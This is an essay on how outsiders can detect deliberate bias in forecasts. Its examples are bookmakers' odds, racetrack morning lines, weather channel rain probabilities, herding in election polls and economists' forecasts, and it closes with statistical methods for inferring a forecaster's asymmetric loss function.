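Hegarty and Whelan compared two betting markets on the same matches and found the favorite-longshot bias in the ordinary market but no sign of it in the handicap market. Few handicap bets have very high or very low chances of winning, so a careful comparison has to use the range of probabilities that both markets cover. The patterns were very different even within that range. The 2026 version of their paper extends the comparison to over 150,000 matches.

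This comparison avoids much of the trouble with popularity, since the same two teams are playing in both markets. Whelan, in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, notes that prices can differ between the markets even when the same bookmakers quote on the same games. A bookmaker that can price a match well for handicap customers has the information to price it well for everyone, so if its ordinary odds are worse, a poor forecasting model is unlikely to be the reason.

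Draws provide a more specific test of Whelan and Hegarty's theory. Bettors might also accept bad odds on longshots because they enjoy betting on them, but the theory depends on disagreement, and people usually disagree less about draws. In an example from *Applications of the Monopoly Model* (Whelan, 2026), Arsenal and Chelsea are evenly matched. One person might give Arsenal a 40% chance of winning and another might give Chelsea 40%, while both agree on the chance of a draw. Under this theory, a bookmaker with market power should take less from bets on draws than from bets on equally unlikely wins, except when one team is a very strong favorite.

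Data on 151,683 matches from 22 leagues closely match this prediction. Bettors often lost little on draws, even though those bets had a low chance of winning. Whelan and Hegarty set the amount of disagreement in the model to make its average overround match the data, so that match isn't independent evidence. But that choice doesn't determine which bets should lose most, and a general taste for unlikely outcomes wouldn't explain why draws are different.

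Risk aversion among competing bookmakers, as in Whelan's model, could still cause the bias in the ordinary market. But it does not easily explain why the two markets differ, since the handicap market's leading firms are the ones that say they avoid risk. One possible reply is that professional gamblers stake more when they are more confident, so balancing their bets need not create a longshot bias, as in the model of Kelly bettors.

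Handicap prices also contain errors. Whelan and Hegarty (2024), in *Returns on Complex Bets*, found that the average return depends on whether a bet includes a refund. For example, when the handicap is a whole number of goals, bettors get their money back if the adjusted score is level. Bets with a possible full refund gave the best value, followed by those with a possible half refund, and bets with no refund tended to be the worst. Sorting bets only by their chance of winning would not reveal this error.

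### Bookmakers that restrict winners and bookmakers that welcome them

The markets differ partly because the firms in them differ. *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets* classifies Ladbrokes, William Hill, Bet365 and Stan James as position-takers, which restrict skilled customers, and Pinnacle and the Asian bookmakers SBOBet, IBCBet and 188Bet as book-balancers. In the 24 hours before each of 2,132 matches, SBOBet changed its odds between consecutive observations 77% of the time, compared with 12.4% for Ladbrokes.

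If this classification is right, bookmakers do not all optimize the same thing. Position-takers pursue profit from a selected group of customers, while book-balancers manage exposure and earn money from volume.

On average, the firms classified as balancing set more accurate odds than the position-takers. Of the six firms tested over 6,396 matches, Pinnacle had the odds that best predicted results, with no detectable longshot bias, while Ladbrokes had the least accurate odds. SBOBet was an exception among the balancing firms. Its ordinary odds had at least as much longshot bias as any position-taker's, and it charged the highest commission of the balancing firms in that market.

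Position-takers could improve their forecasts by copying the better odds, which are public, but they do so only partly. *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* compares SBOBet and Ladbrokes over the same season. Earlier odds from the two firms explained almost 9% of the variation in Ladbrokes' price changes but only 0.2% of that in SBOBet's, and Ladbrokes tended to move toward SBOBet. Informed bettors therefore seem to influence Ladbrokes' prices even when it refuses their bets.

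The remaining gaps between the two groups' odds were large enough to create arbitrage in 545 of the 2,132 matches, so someone could have combined bets at different bookmakers to profit whatever the result. In 51% of these cases, a position-taker had the best odds on the favorite and a book-balancer had the best odds on the longshot. The reverse occurred in 33%. The researchers suggest that position-takers deliberately offer good prices on popular bets to attract customers, and use restrictions to keep out anyone who bets only at those prices.

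Slow updating could also explain many of these gaps, because a bookmaker that seldom changes its odds will sometimes offer an outdated price. Excluding one unusual firm, Stan James, cut the number of arbitrage opportunities by almost half. The gaps show that position-takers don't always match the best available forecast, but not how much of the difference is intentional.

The evidence that the other group balances its books is indirect. The researchers relied on conversations with bettors, the companies' own descriptions and the frequency of price changes. They had no records of the amounts staked. Frequent price changes are consistent with balancing, but also with a bookmaker learning from skilled customers. Pinnacle describes both, saying that it doesn't take positions and that it needs skilled bettors to "help tighten our odds".

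Whelan and Hegarty describe the same handicap market without assuming that bookmakers balance bets. In their account, these bookmakers maximize profit like other firms, and offer low margins and accurate prices because their customers are very sensitive to price. Odds from this market can't show which account is right. Data on the bookmakers' liabilities could help, particularly for games where a large imbalance remained after skilled bettors had stopped moving the price.

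## Evidence from forecasts that carry no bet

Bookmakers have to honor their odds, so competition and liability can affect those odds as much as any forecast does. Many other published forecasts carry no such commitment; a weather channel, for example, pays out nothing when it rains. If its forecasts are wrong in a consistent direction, the need to balance bets can't be the reason, though the channel may still want viewers or fear blame.

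The forecast closest to a bookmaker's price is the morning line at North American racetracks, a list in which the track's oddsmaker predicts the final odds for each horse. These tracks use parimutuel betting, in which all the bets on a race go into a pool, the track keeps a fixed share called the takeout, and those who backed the winner divide the rest. The bets therefore determine the odds, and the morning line has no effect on what the track pays.

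### Morning lines against results and final odds

Green, Lee and Rothschild (2018), in *The Favorite-Longshot Midas*, collected morning lines from 30 tracks over 17 months between 2016 and 2018. Their data cover 30,631 races and 238,297 starts (one horse running in one race). They converted the odds to implied probabilities as they would a bookmaker's odds, with the takeout in place of the commission. This conversion turns odds of 30 to 1, which pay a profit of 30 for each 1 staked, into a chance of just under 3%.

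The table adds some figures from a later version of the paper, *Parallax and Tax* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2019).

| Horses | Implied chance of winning | Share that won |
|---|---|---|
| Given an implied 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Listed at 1 to 1 (557 starts) | About 40% | 56% |
| Listed at 30 to 1 (7,869 starts) | About 3% | 1.1% |
| Listed at 50 to 1 or longer (588 starts) | About 2% | 0.3% |

Oddsmakers are supposed to predict the betting, not the winner, so these figures alone don't show that they do their job badly. If the public bets too much on longshots, an accurate morning line will overstate the longshots' chances too. The fairer comparison is with the final odds, and the morning lines are inaccurate by that measure too. Horses listed at 1 to 1 started at about 1 to 2 on average, and horses listed at 30 to 1 started at more than 50 to 1. In general, odds listed at shorter than 4 to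 1 ended up shorter and longer ones ended up longer, so oddsmakers would have predicted the betting better by publishing more extreme odds.

### How a misleading line could raise revenue

Green and colleagues argue that this error is profitable for the track. A track collects its takeout whoever wins, so it earns more only when people bet more. In their model, casual bettors believe the morning line. Informed bettors know the true chances, bet just before the race, and get a rebate from the track, which is a refund of part of each stake whether they win or lose.

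Take a race between two horses with a takeout of 20%. The favorite has a 60% chance, but the morning line implies 50%. Casual bettors stake $100 in total. The model then works as follows:

1. Casual bettors believe the line and put $50 on each horse. At this point the pool would pay $1.60 for each dollar on the winner.
2. A dollar on the favorite is worth 96 cents on average, and a dollar on the longshot is worth 64 cents.
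3. Informed bettors would still lose 4 cents per dollar on the favorite, so the track offers them a rebate. The most profitable rebate is 12.8 cents per dollar.
4. Informed bettors stake $11.24 on the favorite. This lowers the value of a dollar on it to 87.2 cents, and with the rebate they break even.
5. The track keeps 7.2 cents of each dollar they stake. That comes to 81 cents, in addition to the $20 from the casual bettors.

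The extra 81 cents comes from the casual bettors, who lose $20.81 on average instead of $20. With an honest line, they would have put $60 on the favorite and $40 on the longshot. A dollar on either horse would then return 80 cents on average, and informed bettors would stay out unless the track refunded its whole takeout. The track never takes any risk on the result. In this model it profits from inviting the skilled customers that a bookmaker with a mispriced game has to keep away.

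The size of the gain depends heavily on what informed bettors know. The 2018 version estimated it at up to 10% of a track's gambling revenue, and the 2019 version at up to 20%. When Green and colleagues let informed bettors use details such as the weather and the length of the race, the estimate rose to between 31% and 68%.

The model's other predictions did well, even though Green and colleagues did not tune it to the final odds. Its predicted returns at given odds differed from the actual ones by an average of 3.8 cents per dollar. Predictions from a model in which bettors overestimate small probabilities were off by 7.0 cents, and those from one in which bettors enjoy risk were off by 9.2 cents. In a separate set of 6,500 races, the odds also moved as the model requires, starting near the morning line and then shortening for the favorite and lengthening for the longshot as the race approached.

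Racetracks profit from informed bettors. Elite Turf Club, a platform for customers who bet at least $20 million a year, belongs to two racetrack companies. In a letter to California's racing regulator, *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (Elite Turf Club, 2024), it reported that computer-assisted bettors supplied about 17% of the money in a sample of win pools at Santa Anita, and 43% of the money that arrived in the last minute. It also calculated that these bettors can raise the effective takeout for everyone else from 20% to 22.5%. This supports the second half of the mechanism, in which the track earns fees from people who beat the casual bettors, but it is not evidence that anyone distorts a morning line to attract them.

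Internal documents might provide that evidence. In October 2025, bettors filed a class action accusing racetracks and betting companies of conspiring to divert money from ordinary players to computer bettors. *AmTote, Elite Turf Club release statement on CAW lawsuit* (Matt Hegarty, 2025) reports that two of the companies said they would "vigorously defend" themselves. Past the Wire's *The Litigation Era* reports that the exchange of documents is on hold.

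### Noise, rounding and caution

An oddsmaker whose only errors were random would produce the opposite pattern. Some horses would be listed at 30 to 1 because the oddsmaker had underrated them, and the public would bet them down, so the group's final odds would be shorter than 30 to 1 on average. A good forecaster allows for this by moving each prediction toward the middle, just far enough for the final odds to match the line on average, but morning lines are even closer to the middle than that.

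A rough calculation shows how much further. Horse Racing Nation's *What are the reasons for morning-line odds errors?* analyzed 46,590 predictions from 2020 to 2022 and found that the lines explained 65.8% of the variation in final odds, which is a correlation of 0.81. The best forecasts with that correlation would be about 19% less spread out than the final odds. Green and colleagues found that morning lines were 36% less spread out. (The two studies used different years and different scales, so the comparison is only approximate.)

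Rounding explains part of the gap. Oddsmakers choose from a fixed list of odds, and the list in Equibase's *It's Post Time* has 20 to 1 and 50 to 1 on either side of 30 to 1. An oddsmaker rounding to the nearest step would put a horse at 30 to 1 only if they expected odds between 25 and 40 to 1, so rounding can't explain an average above 50 to 1. Some oddsmakers have described an "unwritten rule never to quote odds larger than 30 to 1", and that rule can explain such an average.

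Such a cap also affects the favorites. Equibase's method gives each horse points that roughly represent its percentage of the pool, and the points in a race should total between 123 and 129. A horse at 30 to 1 gets 3 points, while one that deserves 60 to 1 should get about 1.6. If four such horses are in the race, the cap gives them about five points too many, which the oddsmaker has to take from other horses. That is enough to turn a 4 to 5 favorite into a 1 to 1 favorite, but it doesn't explain why horses listed at 1 to 1 start at 1 to 2, which would take about 17 points. A cap at 30 to 1 also doesn't explain errors at shorter odds. America's Best Racing's *Use the Morning Line to Your Advantage* tells bettors that horses listed at 20 to 1 quite often start at 50 to 1 or worse.

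Caution accounts for more of the pattern, and oddsmakers admit to it. Joe Kristufek, who set the line at Arlington Park in Illinois, describes in the Equibase article a "somewhat conservative approach" and says that no oddsmaker wants to see a horse listed at 30 to 1 start at 5 to 1. Little (2017), in *Inside the world of Morning-Line Odds Makers*, writes from experience that when the oddsmaker had named the wrong favorite, people complained if the true favorite won but said little if it lost. Dave Brower, another oddsmaker in the article, regretted listing a horse at 15 to 1 that started at 2 to 1, and thought that 8 to 1 would have looked less bad. Avoiding extreme odds is a form of exposure management that protects the oddsmaker from the worst embarrassments but produces many small errors that nobody notices.

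Jon White, an oddsmaker known for care, says he aims to predict what the public will do, but even his lines show this habit. Golden's *Odds Makers* lists the odds he set for the 14 winners at the 2019 Breeders' Cup. All six winners he listed at 6 to 1 or longer started at longer odds, including a 20-to-1 shot that started at 45 to 1. Of the six he listed at shorter than 4 to 1, four started at shorter odds and two exactly as listed. The sample is tiny, but the errors go in the usual direction.

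### What the differences between tracks add

Human caution does not adequately explain the error in morning lines, because the error varied between tracks. Some tracks, such as Parx in Pennsylvania, published well-calibrated lines, while others, such as Charles Town in West Virginia, did not. Bettors' losses varied too. Someone who picked horses at random would lose about the takeout at some tracks and up to twice as much at others. Across the 30 tracks, such a bettor lost more where the morning line was worse calibrated, with a correlation of −0.63. Green and colleagues take this as evidence that casual bettors follow the line, since there is no obvious reason for a taste for longshots to vary so much between tracks.

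Causation could also run the other way. An oddsmaker tries to predict the public's bets, so at a track where the public favors longshots, an honest oddsmaker's line should reflect that. This can't explain all of the bias, because the lines are more biased than the final odds they are meant to predict, but it could explain much of the variation between tracks.

Skill is another possible cause. Horse Racing Nation found that large racing circuits published more accurate lines than small ones, even after adjusting for field and pool size. Small tracks may have less experienced oddsmakers. Green and colleagues suggest instead that tracks with an uncertain future have less to lose by misleading customers. Their one example is Canterbury Park in Minnesota, where betting was falling and horses listed at 20 to 1 won 1.1% of the time, against an implied 4.2%. Both explanations predict less accurate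 lines at struggling tracks.

Green and colleagues supported their argument by noting that Japanese tracks publish ratings instead of morning-line odds, and by citing earlier work that found no favorite-longshot bias there. But Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, found the bias in races run by Japan's national racing body from 2004 to 2023. This weakens the argument, because it shows that the bias can arise without a misleading line. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, attribute the bias to bettors who act on private information without seeing the final odds, and Snowberg and Wolfers to bettors who misjudge probabilities. Neither theory explains why morning lines are too timid, but both leave less of the bias in final odds for the lines to explain.

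Changes of oddsmaker would make a better test, because the track and its customers stay the same. Little mentions that the Meadowlands in New Jersey had five oddsmakers in 17 months, one of them an automated system. If the bias in the final odds rose and fell with the bias in each oddsmaker's lines, that would show that bettors follow the line. To learn why the lines were biased, an auditor would still need the instructions that managers gave the oddsmakers.

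In the 2018 version, Green and colleagues called the deception strategic, but in 2019 they wrote that they could not say why most tracks publish miscalibrated predictions, and that their evidence did not necessarily point to intent. Based on the oddsmakers' own accounts, caution is the better-supported motive, although a track can profit from a cautious line it did not ask for.

### Small chances of rain

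Weather forecasters also get more blame for some errors than for others. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of the American broadcaster's forecasts at 42 locations. Among forecasts for the next few days, those between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% were not. Overall, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September. The journalist Nate Silver reports in *The Weatherman Is Not a Moron* (2012) that for years, when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time.

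The pattern suggests that the channel was managing its exposure, since viewers who get wet after a dry forecast are angry, while those who carry an umbrella on a sunny day hardly notice. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, confirmed this, telling Silver that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". In another passage, which Econlib quotes, Silver calls the practice deliberate and says the channel was willing to admit it. He also found that the National Weather Service, a government agency with no advertisers to please, published well-calibrated forecasts, so the bias was not due to the limits of forecasting science.

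Without the admission, an outsider might have thought the forecaster leaned toward rain for the readers' benefit, since getting soaked is worse for most people than carrying an umbrella they don't need. Under certain assumptions, statisticians can estimate from a forecaster's errors how much worse the forecaster treats one kind of error than the other. But a probability is meant to let readers weigh the consequences themselves. If the chance of rain is 5% and the forecast is 20%, someone who would cancel a picnic at 15% but not at 5% makes the wrong decision.

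Bickel, Floehr and Kim report in *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that the channel also artificially avoided forecasts of 50% in the earlier data. This is hard to explain by accuracy, because the weather gives a forecaster no reason to skip that number. A gap at one particular value is a sign of a publishing policy, and an outsider can find it without knowing whether it rained.

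Later figures are less one-sided. The final version of that study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), covers almost 13 million forecasts from three providers, made over two years from November 2008. When the channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained 16% of the time in California and Nevada (*TWC West*, 2011) and 14% of the time in four Midwestern states (*TWC East North Central*, 2011). These averages include forecasts for up to nine days ahead, so they don't prove that the bias for the next day or two had shrunk.

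The main problem with forecasts made nine days ahead was a lack of skill. In the Midwest, it rained 21% of the time after a forecast of 0% and 31% of the time after a forecast of 60%. A broadcaster that only wanted to avoid surprising people with rain would not have published 0% for days when the chance was about one in five. An auditor who averaged over all lead times would mix the deliberate bias with this ordinary error.

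### Polls that agree too closely

Pollsters face a similar temptation just before an election. They will look foolish if their result differs from all the others and is wrong, but they attract little blame for an error that other pollsters share. "Herding" means adjusting or withholding results to stay close to other polls. An auditor can look for it before anyone votes by checking whether polls differ less than random sampling should make them differ.

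If a poll of n people gives two candidates shares a and b, the standard deviation of the lead due to sampling is

√((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

In a poll of 800 people with both candidates at 48%, the standard error of the lead is about 3.5 percentage points. Even if the race is exactly tied, nearly half of such polls should show one candidate ahead by more than 2.5 points.

Silver applied this test to the 2024 US presidential election in an article for the newsletter Silver Bulletin. In the seven swing states, 249 polls included at least some interviews from October. If every state had been exactly tied, about 55% of the polls, or 137, should have shown a lead of 2.5 points or less. Instead, 193 did, or 78%. That is about seven standard deviations above the expected number, and Silver put the odds against it at 9.5 trillion to one. In Wisconsin, 33 of 36 polls were that close. Assuming a tie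 favors the pollsters, because close polls are rarer when one candidate has a real lead, and Donald Trump won Arizona by more than five points.

The test shows that the polls did not behave like independent random samples, but honest pollsters also adjust their samples before publishing. In 2024 many of them weighted their respondents so that the share who remembered voting for each candidate in 2020 matched the actual result. This removes much of the random variation. If everyone in the sample voted last time and remembers it correctly, and 95% are sticking with the same party, the standard deviation of the lead falls from 3.5 points to about 1.5, and about 90% of polls in a tied race should show a lead of 2.5 points or less. Real polls don't fully meet these assumptions, but the 78% that Silver found is well within the range that weighting could produce.

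Comparing pollsters doesn't show whether some of them herded. Silver saw little sign of herding in the polls by the New York Times and Siena College, which are among the most highly rated. But those polls did not weight by past vote, so their results should have varied more than those of polls that did, even if no pollster herded.

The best evidence of a motive for herding is a pollster's own admission. On the eve of the 2015 British election, when other polls showed the two main parties level, Survation had a poll showing the Conservatives six points ahead. Its chief executive, Damian Lyons Lowe, later wrote that he had "chickened out" of publishing it. The Conservatives won by about that margin. Pollsters also have reason to fear publishing an outlier. In 2024 Ann Selzer published a poll showing Kamala Harris three points ahead in Iowa. Trump won the state by 13 points and then sued her.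 To distinguish herding from honest weighting, an auditor would need the raw responses, any unpublished polls, and proof that the pollster chose the weights before seeing the results.

### Economists with a reputation to build

A desire for attention can spread forecasts out, unlike the fear of blame that pulls pollsters together. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists whose employers reward them both for accuracy and for the publicity of having made the year's best forecast. Suppose 40 economists agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If only publicity matters, and those who turn out to be right share it equally, they shouldn't all forecast 2%. Each would get a fortieth of the publicity half the time, whereas one who switched to 3% would get all of it a quarter of the time.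 No one gains by switching once 20 forecast 2%, ten forecast 1% and ten forecast 3%, so a reader would see widely different forecasts from economists with identical beliefs.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, show that concern for reputation can also pull forecasts toward the common view. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, and an economist's private analysis, which is as reliable as that shared expectation, points to 4%. The honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume honesty will infer that the analysis pointed to 4%, and will later judge the economist by how close that figure was to actual growth. Because the economist expects growth of 3%, he or she would rather have clients infer that the analysis pointed to 3%, and can make them do so by publishing 2.5%. If clients expect this adjustment, it no longer misleads them, and in equilibrium the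 forecasts become vaguer instead of leaning toward the common view. In a contest with one winner, Ottaviani and Sørensen find exaggeration, as Laster and colleagues do.

An auditor can test for exaggeration or herding by comparing forecasts with both the consensus and the outcome. If economists who forecast growth one point above the consensus are, on average, half a point too high, they are exaggerating. If growth is, on average, even higher than they forecast, they are herding. But the test can't distinguish deliberate exaggeration for publicity from overconfidence, because an economist who trusts a private model too much will also forecast too far from the consensus.

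Laster and colleagues studied 20 years of growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a survey that publishes each forecast under the forecaster's name. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. Those at independent forecasting firms, which gain most from publicity, strayed furthest. This supports the explanation that forecasters stray to attract publicity, although such firms might also hire people who are more confident in their own views.

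The audience also affects forecasts. Owen Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists in *Business Week*'s survey, which printed their names, made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. Tom Stark (1997) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia repeated the analysis from an early version of that paper on the bank's own survey, where forecasts are anonymous, and his results contradicted Lamont's. If age simply made economists more stubborn, it should have done so in both surveys. The surveys differ in other ways, including who takes part, so a stronger test would compare the forecasts the same economist gave to both in the same month.

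## Statistical methods for recovering a forecaster's objective, and their limits

A forecaster whose errors are consistently in one direction may be using information badly, or may prefer errors in that direction. The usual tests of economic forecasts can't distinguish these explanations. They check whether the errors average zero and are unrelated to anything the forecaster knew, but a forecaster who uses information well is sure to pass only if the aim is to minimize the average squared error. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that even a small difference in how much a forecaster minds predicting too high or too low can undermine these tests.

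The same economists proposed an alternative in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005). They assume that the forecaster is rational and ask what penalties for errors would make the observed forecasts optimal. If no plausible penalties would, they reject the assumption.

### Estimating the cost of each kind of error

The method starts with a family of loss functions, which assign a penalty to each prediction error. Let e be the outcome minus the forecast. The loss is α|e|ᵖ when the forecast is too low and (1 − α)|e|ᵖ when it is too high, so if α is 0.5, errors of the same size in either direction have equal loss. The analyst chooses p in advance, usually 1 for absolute error or 2 for squared error, and estimates α from the record of forecasts and outcomes.

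With absolute error, the estimate takes only a count. Suppose the forecaster considers raising a forecast by a small amount. This adds 1 − α per unit to the cost if the outcome falls below the forecast, and saves α per unit if it falls above. If F is the probability that the outcome falls below, the best forecast is where

(1 − α)F = α(1 − F)

which simplifies to F = α. So the estimate of α is the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast. If 70 of 100 did, the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.05. The forecaster behaves as if underprediction cost 0.70/0.30, or 2.3 times, as much as overprediction. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is wide, from about 1.6 to 3.8.

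With squared error, the size of the errors matters too, and α is the total size of the overpredictions divided by the total size of all the errors. Suppose the 70 overpredictions in this record averaged one unit and the 30 underpredictions averaged three. The estimate of α is then 70/160, or 0.44, which gives overprediction the heavier penalty, so the analyst's choice of p has reversed the conclusion.

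A single count can't show whether the forecaster is rational, because some α will always fit it. The test also needs something the forecaster knew at the time, which economists call an instrument. Suppose interest rates were rising when the forecaster made 50 of the 100 forecasts, and 45 of those were too high, compared with 25 of the other 50. A rational forecaster with a constant α would have been too high equally often in both groups. The gap between 90% and 50% is more than four standard errors, so no single α fits both groups. The forecaster may have ignored interest rates, or α may have differed between the groups.

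### Budget forecasts as an application

*Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002), an earlier version of the work, applied the method to budget forecasts for the G7 countries by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD. Politics might well make one kind of error in these forecasts worse for the forecaster than the other. The IMF data cover 1976 to 1995. For Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the IMF's current-year forecasts overstated the deficit in 15 or 17 of the 20 years, depending on the country.

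With instruments beyond the count, the absolute-error estimates of α for these four countries were all 0.25 or lower. The data record surpluses, so an α of 0.25 means that the loss from underpredicting a deficit was three times the loss from overpredicting it. With the count alone, France's estimate was exactly 0.50 and Canada's was 0.65, which implies a greater loss from overpredicting a deficit in Canada's case.

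Allowing for asymmetric loss made the forecasters look much more rational. Under symmetric absolute error, 36 tests across the two organizations rejected rationality at the 5% level, but only seven did once α was free to vary. For squared error, the number fell from 40 to seven. Part of this drop is automatic, since a free parameter makes any record easier to fit. With about 20 observations per series, the tests would also often miss real mistakes.

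The evidence of asymmetry was weaker in later data. Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023), in *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions*, repeated the absolute-error analysis on forecasts from 1980 to 2017 and rejected symmetry in about 10% of tests, compared with 46% in the original study. For the IMF's current-year forecasts, the simple count showed no significant asymmetry in any of the seven countries. The IMF's priorities may have changed, or the first 20 years may have been unusual, but we can't tell which from the records of forecasts and outcomes.

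The choice of instruments can also change the answer. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (Lee and Wang, 2025) examines the average forecast in a survey of American professional forecasters, assuming squared error. For growth in housing investment, α was 0.55 with every instrument and 0.35 with instruments selected by a statistical procedure. The lower figure would mean that the loss from overprediction is nearly twice the loss from underprediction, while the higher one suggests no clear preference. For consumption growth, the procedure gave 0.23, but the accompanying test rejected rationality, so that figure can't be read directly as a ratio of losses. An average of many people's forecasts also need not be the best forecast under any one person's loss function.

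### When a skewed outcome looks like a preference

The absolute-error method can find a preference where none exists. Suppose an engineer forecasts how long a part will last, and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 months. Many parts fail early and a few last very long, so about 63% (1 − 1/e) fail before the mean. If the engineer honestly forecasts 10 months each time, the estimate of α will be about 0.63, as if the engineer considered underprediction 1.7 times as bad as overprediction. With 100 parts, the difference from 0.5, the value for no preference, would be statistically significant.

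Assuming squared error would give the right α here, 0.50, because the mean is the best forecast under symmetric squared error. But for an engineer who forecasts the median, 6.9 months, the same assumption would give an α of 0.28, as if the engineer penalized overprediction 2.6 times as heavily as underprediction. To interpret the errors, an auditor has to know which summary of the distribution the forecaster meant to give. The forecaster's instructions may specify this, but it is better to collect forecasts of the whole distribution, or at least of several points on it.

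Statisticians call such a summary a functional. Examples include the mean, the median and any other quantile, such as the value that outcomes have a 70% chance of falling below. An expectile is the squared-error equivalent of a quantile. It is the best forecast when the squared errors of overestimates and underestimates are weighted differently.

Some records fit more than one functional equally well. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2019) gives an example in which outcomes are normally distributed around a value the forecaster knows, and the forecaster always publishes a forecast a quarter of a standard deviation below that value. This forecast is both the 40% quantile and the 35% expectile. The forecaster therefore appears to penalize overprediction 1.5 times as heavily as underprediction under absolute error, and about 1.9 times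 as heavily under squared error.

The two descriptions give the same forecast whenever the distribution keeps its shape, so more data could help only if the shape changed, for example if outcomes became skewed in some periods. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) found a similar ambiguity in real data. A forecast of no change in the dollar-euro exchange rate was consistent with being the mean, the median or the mode (the most likely value).

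### Different losses with the same best forecast

Even an auditor who knows that a forecaster states the mean can't work out the forecaster's costs. Squared error is one of many loss functions for which the mean is the best forecast. As Schmidt and colleagues explain, any smooth convex function φ produces another, with x as the forecast and y as the outcome:

L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

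The table compares three of these loss functions for a quantity that is always positive, when the outcome is 10. Values can be compared only within a row, because the units differ between rows.

| Choice of φ(x) | Cost of forecasting 5 | Cost of forecasting 15 | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² (squared error) | 25 | 25 | Neither |
| −log x | 0.31 | 0.07 | Underprediction, by a factor of 4.3 |
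| x³ | 500 | 1,000 | Overprediction, by a factor of 2 |

Three forecasters with these costs and the same beliefs would always publish identical forecasts. One is penalized more heavily for underprediction and another for overprediction, but each minimizes its expected cost by forecasting the mean.

Quantiles have the same problem. Monostoriné Grolmusz, in a chapter written with Robert Lieli and Maxwell Stinchcombe, shows that the budget forecasts fit loss functions that are asymmetric in either direction. Elliott and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the loss depends only on the error, not on the level of the forecast or the outcome. That may be unrealistic, since a central bank may care more about missing inflation by one percentage point when inflation is 9% than when it is 3%. The assumption therefore needs a justification from outside the data, such as a contract that fines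 a supplier a fixed amount for each unit of error. Monostoriné Grolmusz notes that applications of the method usually omit this justification.

Schmidt and colleagues recommend estimating the functional without trying to estimate the loss function. They did this for the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of next-quarter economic growth, using 176 quarters between 1969 and 2012. Forecasts made at the end of the preceding quarter fit a constant quantile of 0.59, with a standard error of 0.04, so growth tended to fall below them slightly more often than not.

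A constant quantile fit the forecasts from the middle of that quarter poorly. In the model that fit better, the quantile rose with the forecast, from about 0.46 when the Fed predicted no growth to 0.71 when it predicted 6%. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that forecasters may exaggerate because the public judges them mostly on extreme events. Overconfidence would produce the same pattern. Since they assumed that the Fed was reporting some quantile, an estimated quantile above 0.5 could also come from an honest mean forecast of a skewed distribution.

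Under every strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster's best report is their true belief, so probability forecasts can't show which of these rules the forecaster faces. The rules still penalize mistakes very differently. If it rains after a forecast of 0%, the Brier penalty is 1, but the logarithmic penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is infinite.

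Restricting the forecasts a forecaster can publish may reveal which scoring rule it is optimizing. If forecasts have to be multiples of 10%, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 4% will publish 0% under the Brier score, because 0% is closer to 4% than 10% is. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster will publish 10% to avoid any chance of an infinite penalty. An auditor who knew the forecaster's beliefs could then identify which of the two scores it was optimizing.

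### Testing a forecast without knowing the loss

Patton and Timmermann test whether a forecast is optimal for some loss function without specifying the function in advance. They describe a trade-off in which assuming less about the loss function requires the auditor to assume more about the process that generates the data.

Suppose outcomes are normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation that change over time. Suppose also that the forecaster's loss depends only on the error, and that doubling every error multiplies all the losses by the same factor. A forecaster who prefers to be too high should then add the same number of standard deviations to the mean each time. If that number is one half, outcomes will fall below the forecast 69% of the time in calm and volatile periods alike. A share that rises to 80% in recessions and falls to 50% in booms would show that the forecasts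 were not the best ones for any loss of this kind. A steady 69% would be consistent with many losses, so the auditor could not tell which one applied.

The test assumes that the shape of the distribution stays constant, and it can reject a good forecast if the shape changes. Auditors can check this assumption against the outcomes more easily than they can check a forecaster's private loss function.

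Patton and Timmermann also estimated a flexible loss function for the Fed, whose shape can vary with economic growth. This flexibility requires a lot of data. Schmidt and colleagues quote Patton and Timmermann's warning that the test needs at least 1,000 observations before its rate of false alarms is close to the intended one, which would take 250 years at four forecasts a year.

### What yes-or-no forecasts reveal

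A simple yes-or-no forecast can say more about costs than a probability, because the forecaster has to decide where to draw the line. Suppose a service warns farmers whenever it thinks the chance of frost is above some threshold c. The best threshold depends on the cost of a missed frost relative to a false alarm:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − c)/c

A threshold of 25% means that a miss costs three times as much.

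Lieli and Stinchcombe showed in 2013 that an outsider can put limits on c without seeing everything the forecaster knew. If the event occurs a share p of the time and the forecaster predicts it a share q of the time, then

(p − q)/(1 − q) ≤ c ≤ p/q

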